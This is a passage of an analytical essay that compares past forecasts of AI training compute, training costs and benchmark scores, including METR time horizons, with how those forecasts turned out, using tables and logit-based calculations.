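The dispute has a limited effect on the answer, because the high estimate removes the pause after AlphaGo Zero but makes AlphaStar such an outlier that a longer pause follows. For the doubling question to resolve No, AlphaStar had to use at least twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, and GPT-3 at least twice as much as AlphaStar. GPT-3 would then have used at least four times as much as AlphaGo Zero, which is possible only if OpenAI's figure for AlphaGo Zero was about double the true value.

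It mattered a good deal to forecasts of the training compute record. A comment copied into the workshop notes started from 28,000 petaflop/s-days and projected a record of more than 200,000 by July 2020. GPT-3, announced in May 2020, used about 3,600.

### How the questions resolved

No official resolution of the three questions seems to be public. Prieto counts 34 resolved questions on the site, 23 of them yes-or-no, and finds no bias in the forecasts overall, but does not list individual results.

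A related question on the main site, Metaculus' *Will an AI be trained using an Avogadro's number of operations* (2019), gives a partial check. It asked whether any run would reach 6 × 10^23 operations before the end of 2019, and it resolved No. The high AlphaStar estimate would have made it a Yes, so the platform evidently didn't accept that estimate. The threshold was less than four times OpenAI's figure for AlphaGo Zero, so by that ruling the record grew less than 8×, let alone 32×, in the 26 months after October 2017.

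The missing resolution details could still change the answer on doubling. If only intervals that began after the question opened counted, AlphaGo Zero's first 18 months as record holder would be excluded. The answer would then depend on whether the record doubled between about April 2019 and April 2021. With the low AlphaStar estimates, that means comparing GPT-3 with AlphaGo Zero. The ratio is 1.9× using Epoch AI's rounded figure for GPT-3 and 2.0× using the 3,600 petaflop/s-days that Lohn and Musser used. The 8× and 32× questions would resolve Yes either way.

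### Three kinds of precedent

The participants counted past periods of the same series, but they could also have based the rate on other technologies or on earlier predictions that a trend was about to end. The table gives the chance that at least one of two separate two-year periods falls short. The recount adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each count, a common small-sample correction, so that zero failures in five doesn't become a probability of zero.

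| Reference class | Less than 2× | Less than 8× | Less than 32× |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop's tally, 2012–2018 | 36% | 64% | 84–96% |
| Recount of the same years | 27% | 27% | 67% |
| AI systems, 1959–2012 | About 75% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| Other technologies, as a random walk growing 10× a year | 1% | 9% | 40% |

Past periods of the series are the most direct evidence, but there are very few of them, and the growth rate changed. In the decades before 2012, when the doubling time was two years, an ordinary period had an even chance of passing without a doubling. Counting from 2012 meant starting when growth was fastest.

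Growth after 2018 was slower too. Epoch AI suggests, without much confidence, that earlier experiments were small for the hardware available, so researchers could scale up quickly until they needed large dedicated clusters. Sevilla and colleagues add the chip shortage of 2020 to 2022, limited budgets and undisclosed models as possible causes. A forecaster in 2019 could have anticipated some of this, but not from a count of five periods.

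Far more data exists for other technologies, and the random-walk row uses the errors that Farmer and Lafond measured. Its probabilities are low mostly because it assumes tenfold growth a year. At 5× a year, they would be 9, 40 and 81 percent. The random walk also describes costs that change every year, whereas a record changes only when the next big project breaks it. The steamship *Great Eastern*'s forty-year record is a closer parallel to AlphaGo Zero, but it was picked for its extreme jump, so it can't be used to estimate a frequency.

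Failed predictions that a trend would end are the least useful precedent here. The long history of wrong predictions about the end of Moore's law would have encouraged a forecaster to answer No to all three questions. Those predictions, like Carey's in July 2018, were about when growth would become impossible or unaffordable, whereas the Metaculus questions needed only a two-year pause. The compute record had already stood for nine months when Carey wrote. It stood for at least another year and a half, and growth later resumed at more than 4× a year.

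By the workshop, the record had stood for 18 months, unless AlphaStar had broken it. If those months counted, the doubling question would resolve Yes after only six more months without a much larger run. The workshop's base rate implied a 67 percent chance of that (0.2^(6/24)), but the final estimates on doubling ranged from 14 to 25 percent. Checking the AlphaStar figure would have improved the forecast more than any choice of reference class.

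## How forecasts of training compute have turned out

The 2019 forecasters thought a two-year pause in the growth of record training compute was unlikely, but it happened. In the autumn of 2022, participants in two tournaments instead underestimated the size and cost of the largest training runs, with median forecasts too low by factors of 3 to 17. Other forecasts from around that time were close, and some were too high, so the 2022 errors need explaining before anyone corrects for them.

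### The largest run in 2023 and 2025

Metaculus ran one of the two tournaments, on 30 measures of human progress taken from the website Our World in Data. Forecasters gave a value for each measure in 2023, 2025, 2032, 2052 and 2122. Metaculus' *Forecasting Our World in Data* describes two groups of forecasters. Nearly 20 professionals, chosen from the most accurate 2 percent of Metaculus users, answered 20 of the questions, with at least ten answering each one. The public tournament drew an average of 19 people per question and offered $8,000 in prizes for accuracy on the 2023 values and another $8,000 for 2025.

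One question, which opened in October 2022, was about the largest training run. Metaculus published its report the following February. The professionals' figures below are medians, and the public figures are a combination weighted toward users with better records. The AI model GPT-5.5 transcribed both sets of figures from the report's tables in an answer that a forum user posted. The outcomes are Epoch AI's estimates for Gemini Ultra and Grok 4.

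| Year | Professionals, FLOP | Public, FLOP | Largest known run, FLOP | Too low by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 6.5 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 | 7.7× and 3.8× |
| 2025 | 2.9 × 10^25 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^26 | 17× and 7.6× |

The transcription fits the report's text, which gives an expected doubling time of around ten months. The professionals' two figures imply a doubling time of 11 months, and the public's imply ten months.

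Errors in the compute estimates can't explain why the forecasts were too low. If Grok 4 used only a third of the compute Epoch AI estimates, the public forecast for 2025 would still be too low by a factor of 2.5. If there was a larger undisclosed run, the forecasts were even further too low.

### A slow trend or an old starting point

The professionals seem to have taken the trend into account. They compared future models with Minerva, a 2022 Google model that was probably the 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP run Metaculus recognised as the record before GPT-4. Doubling that figure every ten months gives 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2025, close to their median. They may have taken the ten-month doubling time from Sevilla and colleagues, who had estimated 9.9 months for the very largest systems.

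The table shows what other assumptions would have given.

| Starting point | Assumed growth | Projection for end of 2025, FLOP | Too low by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 × 10^24 at the end of 2022 | Doubling every 10 months | 3.3 × 10^25 | 15× |
| The same | Doubling every 6 months | 1.7 × 10^26 | 2.9× |
| The same | 5× a year | 3.4 × 10^26 | 1.5× |
| GPT-4, 2 × 10^25 in August 2022 | Doubling every 10 months | 3.2 × 10^26 | 1.6× |

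Changing either the growth rate or the starting point removes most of the error. A six-month doubling time had been published by 2022, so a forecaster could have chosen it. The starting point was harder to get right. OpenAI had apparently trained GPT-4 by August 2022, two months before the question opened, but did not announce it until March 2023 and never disclosed its compute. The forecasters knew that GPT-4 was coming, but not that its training had probably already used three times as much compute as the professionals' median forecast for the end of 2023.

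The last row is the least certain, because the GPT-4 figure is one of Epoch AI's speculative estimates. But any forecast of the compute record has to deal with public figures that are usually out of date, because developers train models months before they announce them. If compute grows fivefold a year, a six-month delay puts the latest public figure behind by a factor of 2.2.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

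The Forecasting Research Institute ran the other tournament from June to October 2022. It wanted to know whether people with opposing views on catastrophic risks could persuade each other, and whether accuracy on short-term questions was correlated with particular beliefs about long-term ones.

The 169 participants went through four stages. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that they first made forecasts alone, then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Teams argued in writing and summarised their reasons for each question. The incentives rewarded accurate forecasts and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

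One question was how much the compute for the largest AI experiment would cost by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs*, reports median forecasts for 2024 of $35 million among superforecasters and $60 million among experts. The median of the superforecasters' 95th percentiles for 2024 was $70 million. Just over 30 superforecasters and 14 to 19 experts answered, and only five to seven of the experts specialised in AI.

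These forecasts were far too low. A later crowd question on Metaculus, *What will the most expensive AI training run be in the following*, resolved at $178 million for its first year. That is five times the superforecasters' median and three times the experts'. It is also well above the amount that a typical superforecaster gave a 5 percent chance of being exceeded.

The real figure for 2024 may be higher still. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion on compute for research and development that year, with 9.6 percent of it, or $480 million, going to final training runs for several models. This is only a rough check because the estimate relies on documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, which included projections for the last quarter.

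The superforecasters' median may already have been too low when they submitted it. Epoch AI put the cost of training GPT-4 at $40 million to $50 million in 2022. As with the Metaculus forecasts, part of the error came from misjudging current levels.

The longer-range forecasts implied that spending would nearly level off. Hadshar calculates in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* that the superforecasters' medians for 2024 and 2050 imply spending would double every 8.4 years. At that rate, the largest training run of 2050 would cost about $300 million, less than twice the figure at which Metaculus resolved the question for 2024. The table compares the implied growth in spending with the default range in Epoch AI's Direct Approach, a model that estimates when AI might transform the economy.

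| Source | Yearly growth in spending on the largest run | Model's median date for transformative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 6.4% to 11% | 2065 |
| Experts | 5.7% to 19.5% | 2052 |
| Epoch AI's defaults | 34% to 91% | 2036 |

The dates in the last column also reflect the tournament's forecasts of slower algorithmic progress, but growth in spending made the largest difference. Changing this one input could therefore move the model's date by decades. The participants probably would not have accepted the model, because when asked directly they gave transformative AI much lower probabilities than the model produces from their own forecasts.

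Discussion made the experts' forecasts on this question less accurate. The experts initially gave much higher forecasts than the superforecasters and lowered them after the debate, while the superforecasters raised theirs only slightly. The experts may have deferred to people with proven forecasting records, or they may have been convinced by the arguments that spending would be low, many of which were reasonable given what was public at the time.

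### Why the participants expected a plateau

The most common approach was to start from the cost of recent projects and multiply it by a modest factor. Several teams noted that the cost of the largest runs had stayed around $10 million for years. One team pointed out that the trend OpenAI published in 2018 implied a cost of $200 million to $1.5 billion by 2021, while GPT-3 had cost only $4.6 million.

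These teams had noticed a real pause after AlphaGo Zero, but that run was a poor baseline because it was so expensive, and by 2022 spending on ordinary large models had caught up with it. AlphaGo Zero was the outlier that made the 2019 questions resolve Yes, and it may also have led the 2022 forecasters to mistake a pause in the record for an end to growth.

The team that made the comparison with GPT-3 also cited a calculation, apparently Carey's from 2018, that spending on the old trend would reach $200 billion by 2023 or 2024. It was right that companies would not pay that much. But $200 billion is almost four orders of magnitude above $35 million, so the argument ruled out the old trend but gave little support to a plateau, because spending could have grown severalfold every year and stayed far below $200 billion.

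The teams also expected a shortage of data. In 2022 DeepMind had shown with its Chinchilla model that developers were making models too large for the amount of text they trained on. One team inferred that GPT-4 would not be much larger than Chinchilla, and that developers would use less compute in the near term. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which takes 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP by the usual rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is about 34 times that. DeepMind's result was a reason to use more data per parameter, and a developer with enough data can still use as much compute as before or more.

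Some of the other reasons Hadshar quotes from the teams' notes were financial. Meta and Google were cutting costs in 2022, and one team thought the period of easy money might be over. Another suggested that researchers had been showing off with large models and that companies would soon act more sensibly. Cheaper chips, better algorithms and the reuse of existing models might also offset the growth in model size.

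A few of the arguments may have been early. One team thought developers would avoid training runs longer than a few months, which would limit the cost of a single experiment. Epoch AI now expects run length to reach a limit around 2027, though costs have kept rising because developers use more chips. The first team also expected developers to eventually build systems from many small parts, so that total spending could rise while each experiment stayed cheap.

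Other participants gave the reasons that turned out to matter most, including competition between rich companies and the money AI could earn, but these reasons had surprisingly little effect on the forecasts. The team that expected developers to spend more as AI created new value still gave a median forecast of $25 million for 2024.

Forecasts based on what companies could afford were higher. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast a $1 billion training run by 2025, though by 2022 she considered this less likely. After the tournament, Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* gave a researcher's best guess of $380 million for 2025, with a 90 percent range of $55 million to $1.5 billion. Even the bottom of that range was above the superforecasters' median for the end of 2024.

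The Metaculus professionals expected a slowdown too, but later. Several thought growth would eventually fall to the rate at which chips improve per dollar, starting between 2025 and 2040. One of them put that rate at 1.35× a year. They also allowed for a runaway increase if AI systems began improving themselves. Nobody can score these forecasts yet, and the failure of the 2025 median is weak evidence about whether growth will slow in the 2030s.

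### Metaculus' continuing questions

Metaculus has also asked about compute and cost in questions that each cover several dates. In January 2021, it opened one on the maximum compute used in any AI experiment. For the earliest date, the combined distribution of 43 forecasters had a median of about 17,000 petaflop/s-days (1.5 × 10^24 FLOP), and its middle half ran from 7,700 to 37,300. Metaculus resolved it at 13,500, so the median was 26 percent too high.

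The question on the most expensive training run opened in June 2023, three months after OpenAI announced GPT-4. For the year that resolved at $178 million, the median forecast from 17 forecasters was $128 million, and the middle half of forecasts fell between $60 million and $214 million. The median was too low by a factor of only 1.4.

Both forecasts were much better than those of autumn 2022, but they were probably easier to make. Users could keep revising until the question closed, so the final median may reflect news from shortly before the deadline. A fair comparison would use forecasts made equally far ahead. In the Our World in Data tournament, the first target date was a little over a year away and the second was more than three years away.

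The same two questions have later dates that had not resolved when Metaculus displayed these figures:

| Question | Median | Middle half of the distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum compute, earlier open date | 5.2 × 10^26 FLOP | 8.4 × 10^25 to 3.8 × 10^27 |
| Maximum compute, later open date | 6.2 × 10^27 FLOP | 6.1 × 10^26 to 8.6 × 10^28 |
| Costliest run, first open year | $379 million | $219 million to $571 million |
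| Costliest run, second open year | $891 million | $639 million to $1 billion or more |
| Costliest run, third open year | About $1 billion | $928 million to $1 billion or more |

Grok 4 came within a few percent of the first compute figure in July 2025. If the record kept growing fivefold a year, it would pass the second early in 2027. Metaculus stopped taking forecasts on that question in March 2025 and plans to resolve it fully at the end of 2030. If the last date is near the end of 2030, the median forecast implies growth of only about 1.6× a year after Grok 4. Losing the contribution from longer training runs would slow growth much less than that.

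The cost medians are less informative for the later years because the question's scale stops at $1 billion. Forecasters who expect a $5 billion run can put their probability above the limit, but the displayed median can't show how far above it they expect the cost to be. The last row is therefore evidence that they expect a cost of at least about $1 billion, not that they expect costs to level off there.

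### Do forecasters always guess too low?

The 2022 forecasts are often taken as evidence that experts and crowds fail to grasp exponential growth. The same Metaculus tournament contains a good counterexample. Its participants also forecast the speed of the world's fastest supercomputer, as measured by the TOP500 list:

| Forecast for 2025 | Median, operations per second | Outcome | Too high by |
|---|---|---|---|
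| Professionals | 4.1 × 10^18 | 1.8 × 10^18 | 2.3× |
| Public | 4.5 × 10^18 | 1.8 × 10^18 | 2.5× |

One professional forecaster explained the calculation. The fastest machine in 2022 performed 1.1 × 10^18 operations a second, and the record had grown 1.53× a year since 2011. Three more years at that rate gives 3.9 × 10^18, close to the group's median. The forecaster understood exponential growth but extrapolated a trend that then slowed to about 1.18× a year.

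The two questions depend on different buyers. Governments pay for many of the machines on the TOP500 list, which mostly run scientific simulations. The participants expected two US government machines, Aurora and El Capitan, to reach full capacity by 2025, although some warned that such machines often start below their advertised speed. Training compute depends on AI companies' budgets, which rose much faster after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

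A separate Metaculus tournament on AI progress had similar results. Open Philanthropy commissioned it in 2019, and by June 2023 Metaculus had resolved 69 of its 111 questions. Prieto found that forecasters showed no bias overall, but they overestimated progress on the compute questions, which were among the biggest surprises, and underestimated benchmark scores.

The overestimates in that tournament tended to be large. When a forecast was too high, the result was more likely to fall below the forecast's 10th percentile than between its 10th and 50th. If the forecasts had been well calibrated, results between the 10th and 50th percentiles would have been four times as common as results below the 10th. The forecasters were therefore too confident as well as too optimistic on these questions. This is evidence against a general tendency to underestimate progress in computing. It doesn't directly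 test forecasts of training runs, because the compute questions were about measures such as chip performance per dollar and the combined speed of the TOP500 machines.

Forecasts of chip prices in the persuasion tournament erred in the other direction. The superforecasters' median for 2024 was 7 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, with a 90 percent range that ended at 1.5 × 10^18. Epoch AI estimates that buyers could already get more than that by 2023. Some participants had used outdated prices and so, without realising it, forecast that computing would become more expensive. Looking up current prices would have prevented this mistake, which is different from misjudging a growth rate.

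The low forecasts of training runs also share a cause. Four come from the Metaculus tournament and two from the persuasion tournament, and all six date from the same few months. They weren't independent, because they relied on the same public record, missed the same undisclosed model and preceded most of the same investment boom. All six would be too low only 1.6 percent of the time if each median had an independent 50 percent chance of being too low, but 50 percent of the time if a single surprise decided them all. The number of errors is therefore not informative, but their size still is, especially since the cost came out so far above the superforecasters' 95th percentile.

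The largest miss in the record of compute forecasts was the 2019 projection from the high AlphaStar figure, which was too high by a factor of more than 55. The worst of the 2022 medians was off by a factor of 17. The 2019 projection came from one commenter rather than a crowd, so the two are not fully comparable. But forecasters who followed OpenAI's 2018 trend in those years generally guessed too high. The teams in the persuasion tournament knew that, and some of their caution was a reaction to it.

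Forecasts that were badly wrong get more attention than those that were roughly right, which also affects how accurate forecasting seems. The persuasion tournament's cost forecast became well known because it was so wrong, while some roughly right forecasts never receive a score. The Metaculus (2024) community gave a 90 percent chance to a training run of 10^26 FLOP, but the site annulled the question in January 2025. Six months later, Grok 4 reached five times that level.

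Multiplying every crowd median by five would have corrected the superforecasters' cost forecast from autumn 2022 and improved the others made then, but it would have made the forecasts on two other questions worse. On the maximum-compute question that opened in 2021, it would have produced 85,000 petaflop/s-days, more than six times the result. On the 2023 question about cost, it would have turned a forecast that was 1.4 times too low into one that was 3.6 times too high.

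## How forecasts of benchmark scores have turned out

Training compute can keep growing at a similar rate for years, but a benchmark score has to stay between 0 and 100 percent. A model that already answers 40 percent of the questions correctly cannot improve fivefold, so forecasters can't correct a benchmark forecast by multiplying it by five. They need a curve that levels off, and they have to guess how soon it will.

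### Scores follow an S-curve

Scores on a new benchmark usually stay near the floor while the questions are too hard for every model. They climb quickly once models can solve typical questions, then level off when only the hardest or faulty ones remain. The standard formula for this S-curve is the logistic function, where t is time, a sets the starting level and b the steepness:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a + b × t)))

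The logit transform turns the curve into a straight line by replacing a score p, written as a fraction, with the natural logarithm of its odds:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × t

A forecaster can fit a line to the logits of past scores, extend it and convert the result back into a score. Suppose the best score on a hypothetical benchmark rises from 10 to 20 percent in six months. Its logit rises by 0.81, from −2.20 to −1.39, which is equivalent to multiplying the odds by 2.25. The table shows three ways to extend those two scores.

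| Months after the first score | Straight line | Exponential | S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 6 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 12 | 30% | 40% | 36% |
| 18 | 40% | 80% | 56% |
| 24 | 50% | 160% | 74% |
| 36 | 70% | 640% | 94% |

If the score follows the S-curve, the straight line is 24 points too low after two years. A line drawn later is too high. For example, extending a rise from 56 to 74 percent over six months gives a forecast of 110 percent a year later.

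The logit method has weaknesses at both ends of the scale. Near the bottom, a few questions determine the slope. On a benchmark with 200 questions, going from one correct answer to two raises the logit by 0.70, almost as much as going from 10 to 20 percent. Near the top, the result depends on the true ceiling, which is below 100 percent if the answer key has errors. A model that scores 80 percent has 20 points left to gain on a perfect benchmark, but only 10 if the key is wrong on a tenth of the questions.

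### Why the time horizon gets an exponential

AI models approach the maximum score on benchmarks so quickly that forecasters rarely have a long trend to extend. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that scores on an old test aren't comparable with scores on its harder replacement, and that nobody can forecast scores on tests that don't exist yet.

METR's time horizon partly avoids this problem because its scale has no upper limit. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, using three sets of tasks that range from a few seconds of human work to about eight hours. For each model, METR fits an S-curve relating the chance of success to the time a skilled person needs, then finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50 or 80 percent. A better model shifts the curve towards longer tasks.

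METR extrapolates the time horizon as an exponential, which fitted the data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. METR rejects a logistic curve because growth has shown no sign of slowing, so small differences in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling. In logistic growth, the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling reached. A horizon at 5 percent of its ceiling would grow only 5 percent more slowly than at the start. A doubling time of 131 days would lengthen to 138, a change too small to detect in measurements that may be off by a factor of two.

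However, the task suite has a ceiling. METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50 percent horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, it estimated about 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. That interval covers more than a year of growth at a 131-day doubling time. Lee (2026) concluded in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artefact. The long tasks also have the least reliable time labels. When METR expanded its suite in January 2026, it had measured human times for only five of the 31 long tasks.

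Extrapolating an exponential also assumes that each doubling is about equally hard. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI models, estimating from the data how difficulty rises with the time a task takes humans. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

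This doesn't explain the recent acceleration, because the best horizon grew faster after the easy stretch than within it. By Lee's figures, it grew from 4 minutes with GPT-4 in March 2023 to 40 minutes with OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, doubling about every six months, mostly within the easy stretch. It then reached 12 hours in 14 months, doubling every three and a half months on harder tasks.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more robust than the horizon estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in how long humans take on the tasks never changed the doubling time by more than 10 percent. But counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. At a 131-day doubling time, that alone makes the date at which a model passes a given horizon about seven to ten weeks earlier.

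### The crowds of 2021 and 2022

Early crowd forecasts of benchmark scores were much too low. In 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, a forecasting company. His *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022) compares them with the results. For June 2022, the forecasters expected a score of 12.7 percent on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and the result was 50.3 percent. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, they expected 57.1 percent and the result was 67.5 percent.

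The MATH forecast implied a gain of only 0.7 in logits, while the actual gain was 2.6. The forecast would still have looked ambitious, because it nearly doubled the previous record of 6.9 percent.

Participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament also underestimated scores on these benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they assigned to the scores that models later reached, including those on QuALITY, a reading comprehension test that uses long texts.

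| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score reached | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score reached | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score reached | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave these results two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did, but still put each below 50%. Like that year's compute errors, these four errors weren't independent, because they all reflect the same rapid improvement in language models.

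The MATH forecasts are still hard to excuse. Google announced the 50.3 percent score at the end of June 2022, early in the tournament. Another gain of 2.6 logits would have raised the score to 93 percent, and even half that gain would have raised it to 79 percent. Forecasters had reason to doubt that such a large gain would happen again, but their low probabilities suggest that many expected progress to slow sharply near 50 percent, where a logistic curve is steepest.

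### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Forecasts for the end of 2025 were much closer. AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked people to predict five benchmark scores, and 421 responded. Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with the results. The starting scores below include those of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI announced while the survey was open.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Starting score | Median forecast | Result |
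|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine-learning problems | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing reported faults in real software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Professional security competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Extremely hard mathematics problems | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right, and those for OSWorld and SWE-Bench Verified were fairly close. The median for Cybench was 20 points too low.

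Epoch AI suggests two causes for the Cybench error, based on the few dozen explanations that respondents gave. Some respondents focused on how hard the tasks were instead of extending the existing trend. Others expected AI companies to avoid reporting high scores, because skill at finding security flaws would attract scrutiny. This second group was forecasting what companies would disclose, which turned out to be more than the group expected.

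On SWE-Bench Verified, the respondents' forecasts were too high. They argued that programming suits reasoning models, that companies train specifically for this benchmark, and that scores rise fast on the steep part of an S-curve. The last argument is flawed because a logistic curve is steepest at half its ceiling, and the starting score of 72 percent was already past that point. The slope there is about a fifth below its maximum if the ceiling is 100 percent, and about a third below if the ceiling is 90 percent.

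A ceiling of 90 percent is plausible, since separate analyses put the benchmark's error rate at 5 to 10 percent, and the models Epoch AI tested had together solved 87 percent of the problems at least once. But faulty questions can't fully explain why the best score was only 81 percent. Epoch AI considers the miss too small to learn much from.

The accuracy of the FrontierMath forecasts was partly luck. The median forecast was about 30 percent below the eventual result before o3 raised the record score from 2 percent to about 25, and about 10 percent above it afterwards. That o3 score came from OpenAI's own test. Epoch AI's test, which was used to resolve the question, put o3 no higher than 18.7 percent, so the real gain over the year was about 22 points. A respondent who started from 24 percent and forecast 40 expected a gain of only 16 points, but still came close to the result because the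 starting point was too high.

RE-Bench and OSWorld have measurement problems too. On RE-Bench, 0 is the performance of the starting code and 1 is a human expert baseline, so scores can exceed 1. Some respondents forecast scores above the theoretical maximum of about 1.82, apparently without checking it. The winning score, from Gemini 3 Pro, covered only five of the seven tasks, and stronger models might have beaten it. A July update changed most of OSWorld's tasks, and about a tenth of all its tasks rely on live web pages.

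Logits give a fairer comparison of the four percentage benchmarks, because a gain of ten points is harder near the ceiling than in the middle:

| Benchmark | Gain the median implied | Actual gain | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 1.11 | 2.14 | 1.03 too low |
| OSWorld | 1.53 | 2.10 | 0.57 too low |
| FrontierMath | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.03 too low |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 1.06 | 0.51 | 0.55 too high |

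On this scale the SWE-Bench error is about as large as the OSWorld error, although the first is 7 points and the second is 13. The actual gains also differed fourfold, so one S-curve can't fit every benchmark. A forecast of no change would have missed by 30 points on average. Someone who had known the average gain in advance and predicted it for all four benchmarks would have missed by 14. The survey medians missed by 10, so respondents evidently knew something about which benchmarks would gain more.

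Some forecasters also gave ranges that they thought had an 80 percent chance of containing the result. Those ranges contained it 70 percent of the time for Cybench, 87 percent for SWE-Bench Verified, and about 81 percent on average across the five benchmarks. Forecasters weren't generally overconfident about benchmarks, but they were about AI companies' revenue, where only 58 percent of the ranges contained the result. The median revenue forecast was $16 billion and the outcome was $30.4 billion.

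### Forecasts of the time horizon

Forecasts of METR's time horizon have missed in both directions. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI speeds up its own development. It projected faster-than-exponential growth, with the 80 percent horizon reaching four hours by the end of 2025. In August, METR measured GPT-5's at 25 minutes. Commenters on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) noted this gap and a second one. The best score on SWE-Bench Verified was about 75 percent, while the scenario had it reaching 85 percent by the end of that month.

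Then forecasts started to look too low. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who had finished third in the AI Digest survey, predicted the 50 percent horizon for the end of the year. The best model at the time had a horizon of about five hours, and the trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours by year-end. Cotra's median forecast was slightly higher, at 24 hours, with a 20th to 80th percentile range of 15 to 40 hours.

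By early March, Cotra (2026) thought that forecast was much too conservative, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* gave a new guess of over 100 hours. Of the 19 tasks in METR's suite that would take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least some of the time.

METR's suite can't settle either forecast, because both medians lie above 16 hours, where its measurements stop being reliable. Adding harder tasks may not fix this. Cotra argues that a project lasting months is often a bundle of shorter tasks that several people could do in parallel. If so, a model that can reliably do two weeks of work might manage much longer projects by dividing them up, and a one-year horizon would not mean much.

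The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a monthly survey run by the Forecasting Research Institute, asked about the 80 percent horizon instead, which was still within METR's range. Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, panellists predicted the longest horizon any model would reach by the end of the year. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports medians of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours.

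On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. That was above the public's median forecast and within half an hour of the other two medians, with more than seven months left in the forecast period.

The medians were below even METR's slowest trend. Going from 1.5 hours on April 20 to 3.4 hours at the end of December means doubling every 216 days. The table applies METR's three published doubling times for the 50 percent horizon, but METR finds very similar trends at 80 percent.

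| Trend | Doubling time | 80 percent horizon at end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' median | 216 days | 3.4 hours |
| METR, since 2019 | 196 days | 3.7 hours |
| METR, since 2023 | 131 days | 5.8 hours |
| METR, since 2024 | 89 days | 10.9 hours |

Part of the error probably came from the starting figure, as with the compute forecasts of 2022. METR can take weeks to test a model and skips some, so its published record often lags behind the best models. The panel's longer forecasts look cautious too. The experts' median date for an 80 percent horizon of eight hours was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2028. Starting from Mythos Preview's horizon, even a 196-day doubling time would reach eight hours by about the end of January 2027.

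Indirect estimates suggest that models' 80 percent horizon may already have passed eight hours. In METR's data, this horizon doubles with each gain of about five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Naam uses this relation to estimate models' horizons and compares them with the length of tasks that AI agents complete inside companies. After allowing for ambiguous assignments and faulty tools, he estimates that OpenAI's models succeeded 80 percent of the time on real research tasks 16 minutes long. Their implied horizon was 33 times that length, or almost nine hours. At Google, the real figure was about nine minutes, and the implied horizon was 41 times as long.

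Some of that gap was expected, because METR measures how long tasks take skilled people who are new to them, and an insider may be up to ten times faster. That leaves a factor of three or four to explain. A forecaster could therefore predict benchmark scores correctly and still be badly wrong about how much work models can do.

### How fast a benchmark can fill up

An S-curve is little help in forecasting a benchmark score that is still near zero, as with ARC-AGI-3. The ARC Prize Foundation launched this test in March 2026. Models have to work out for themselves what to do in unfamiliar interactive environments. According to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), humans could solve all the environments, while frontier models scored under 1 percent.

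In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard ARC-AGI-3 setup and 100 percent on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Even the lower score is a gain of at least 5.5 logits in eight months. Scores on Cybench, the fastest-improving benchmark in the AI Digest survey, rose 2.1 logits in a year. A forecaster who assumed Cybench's rate for ARC-AGI-3, starting from 1 percent, would have predicted about 4 percent for November.

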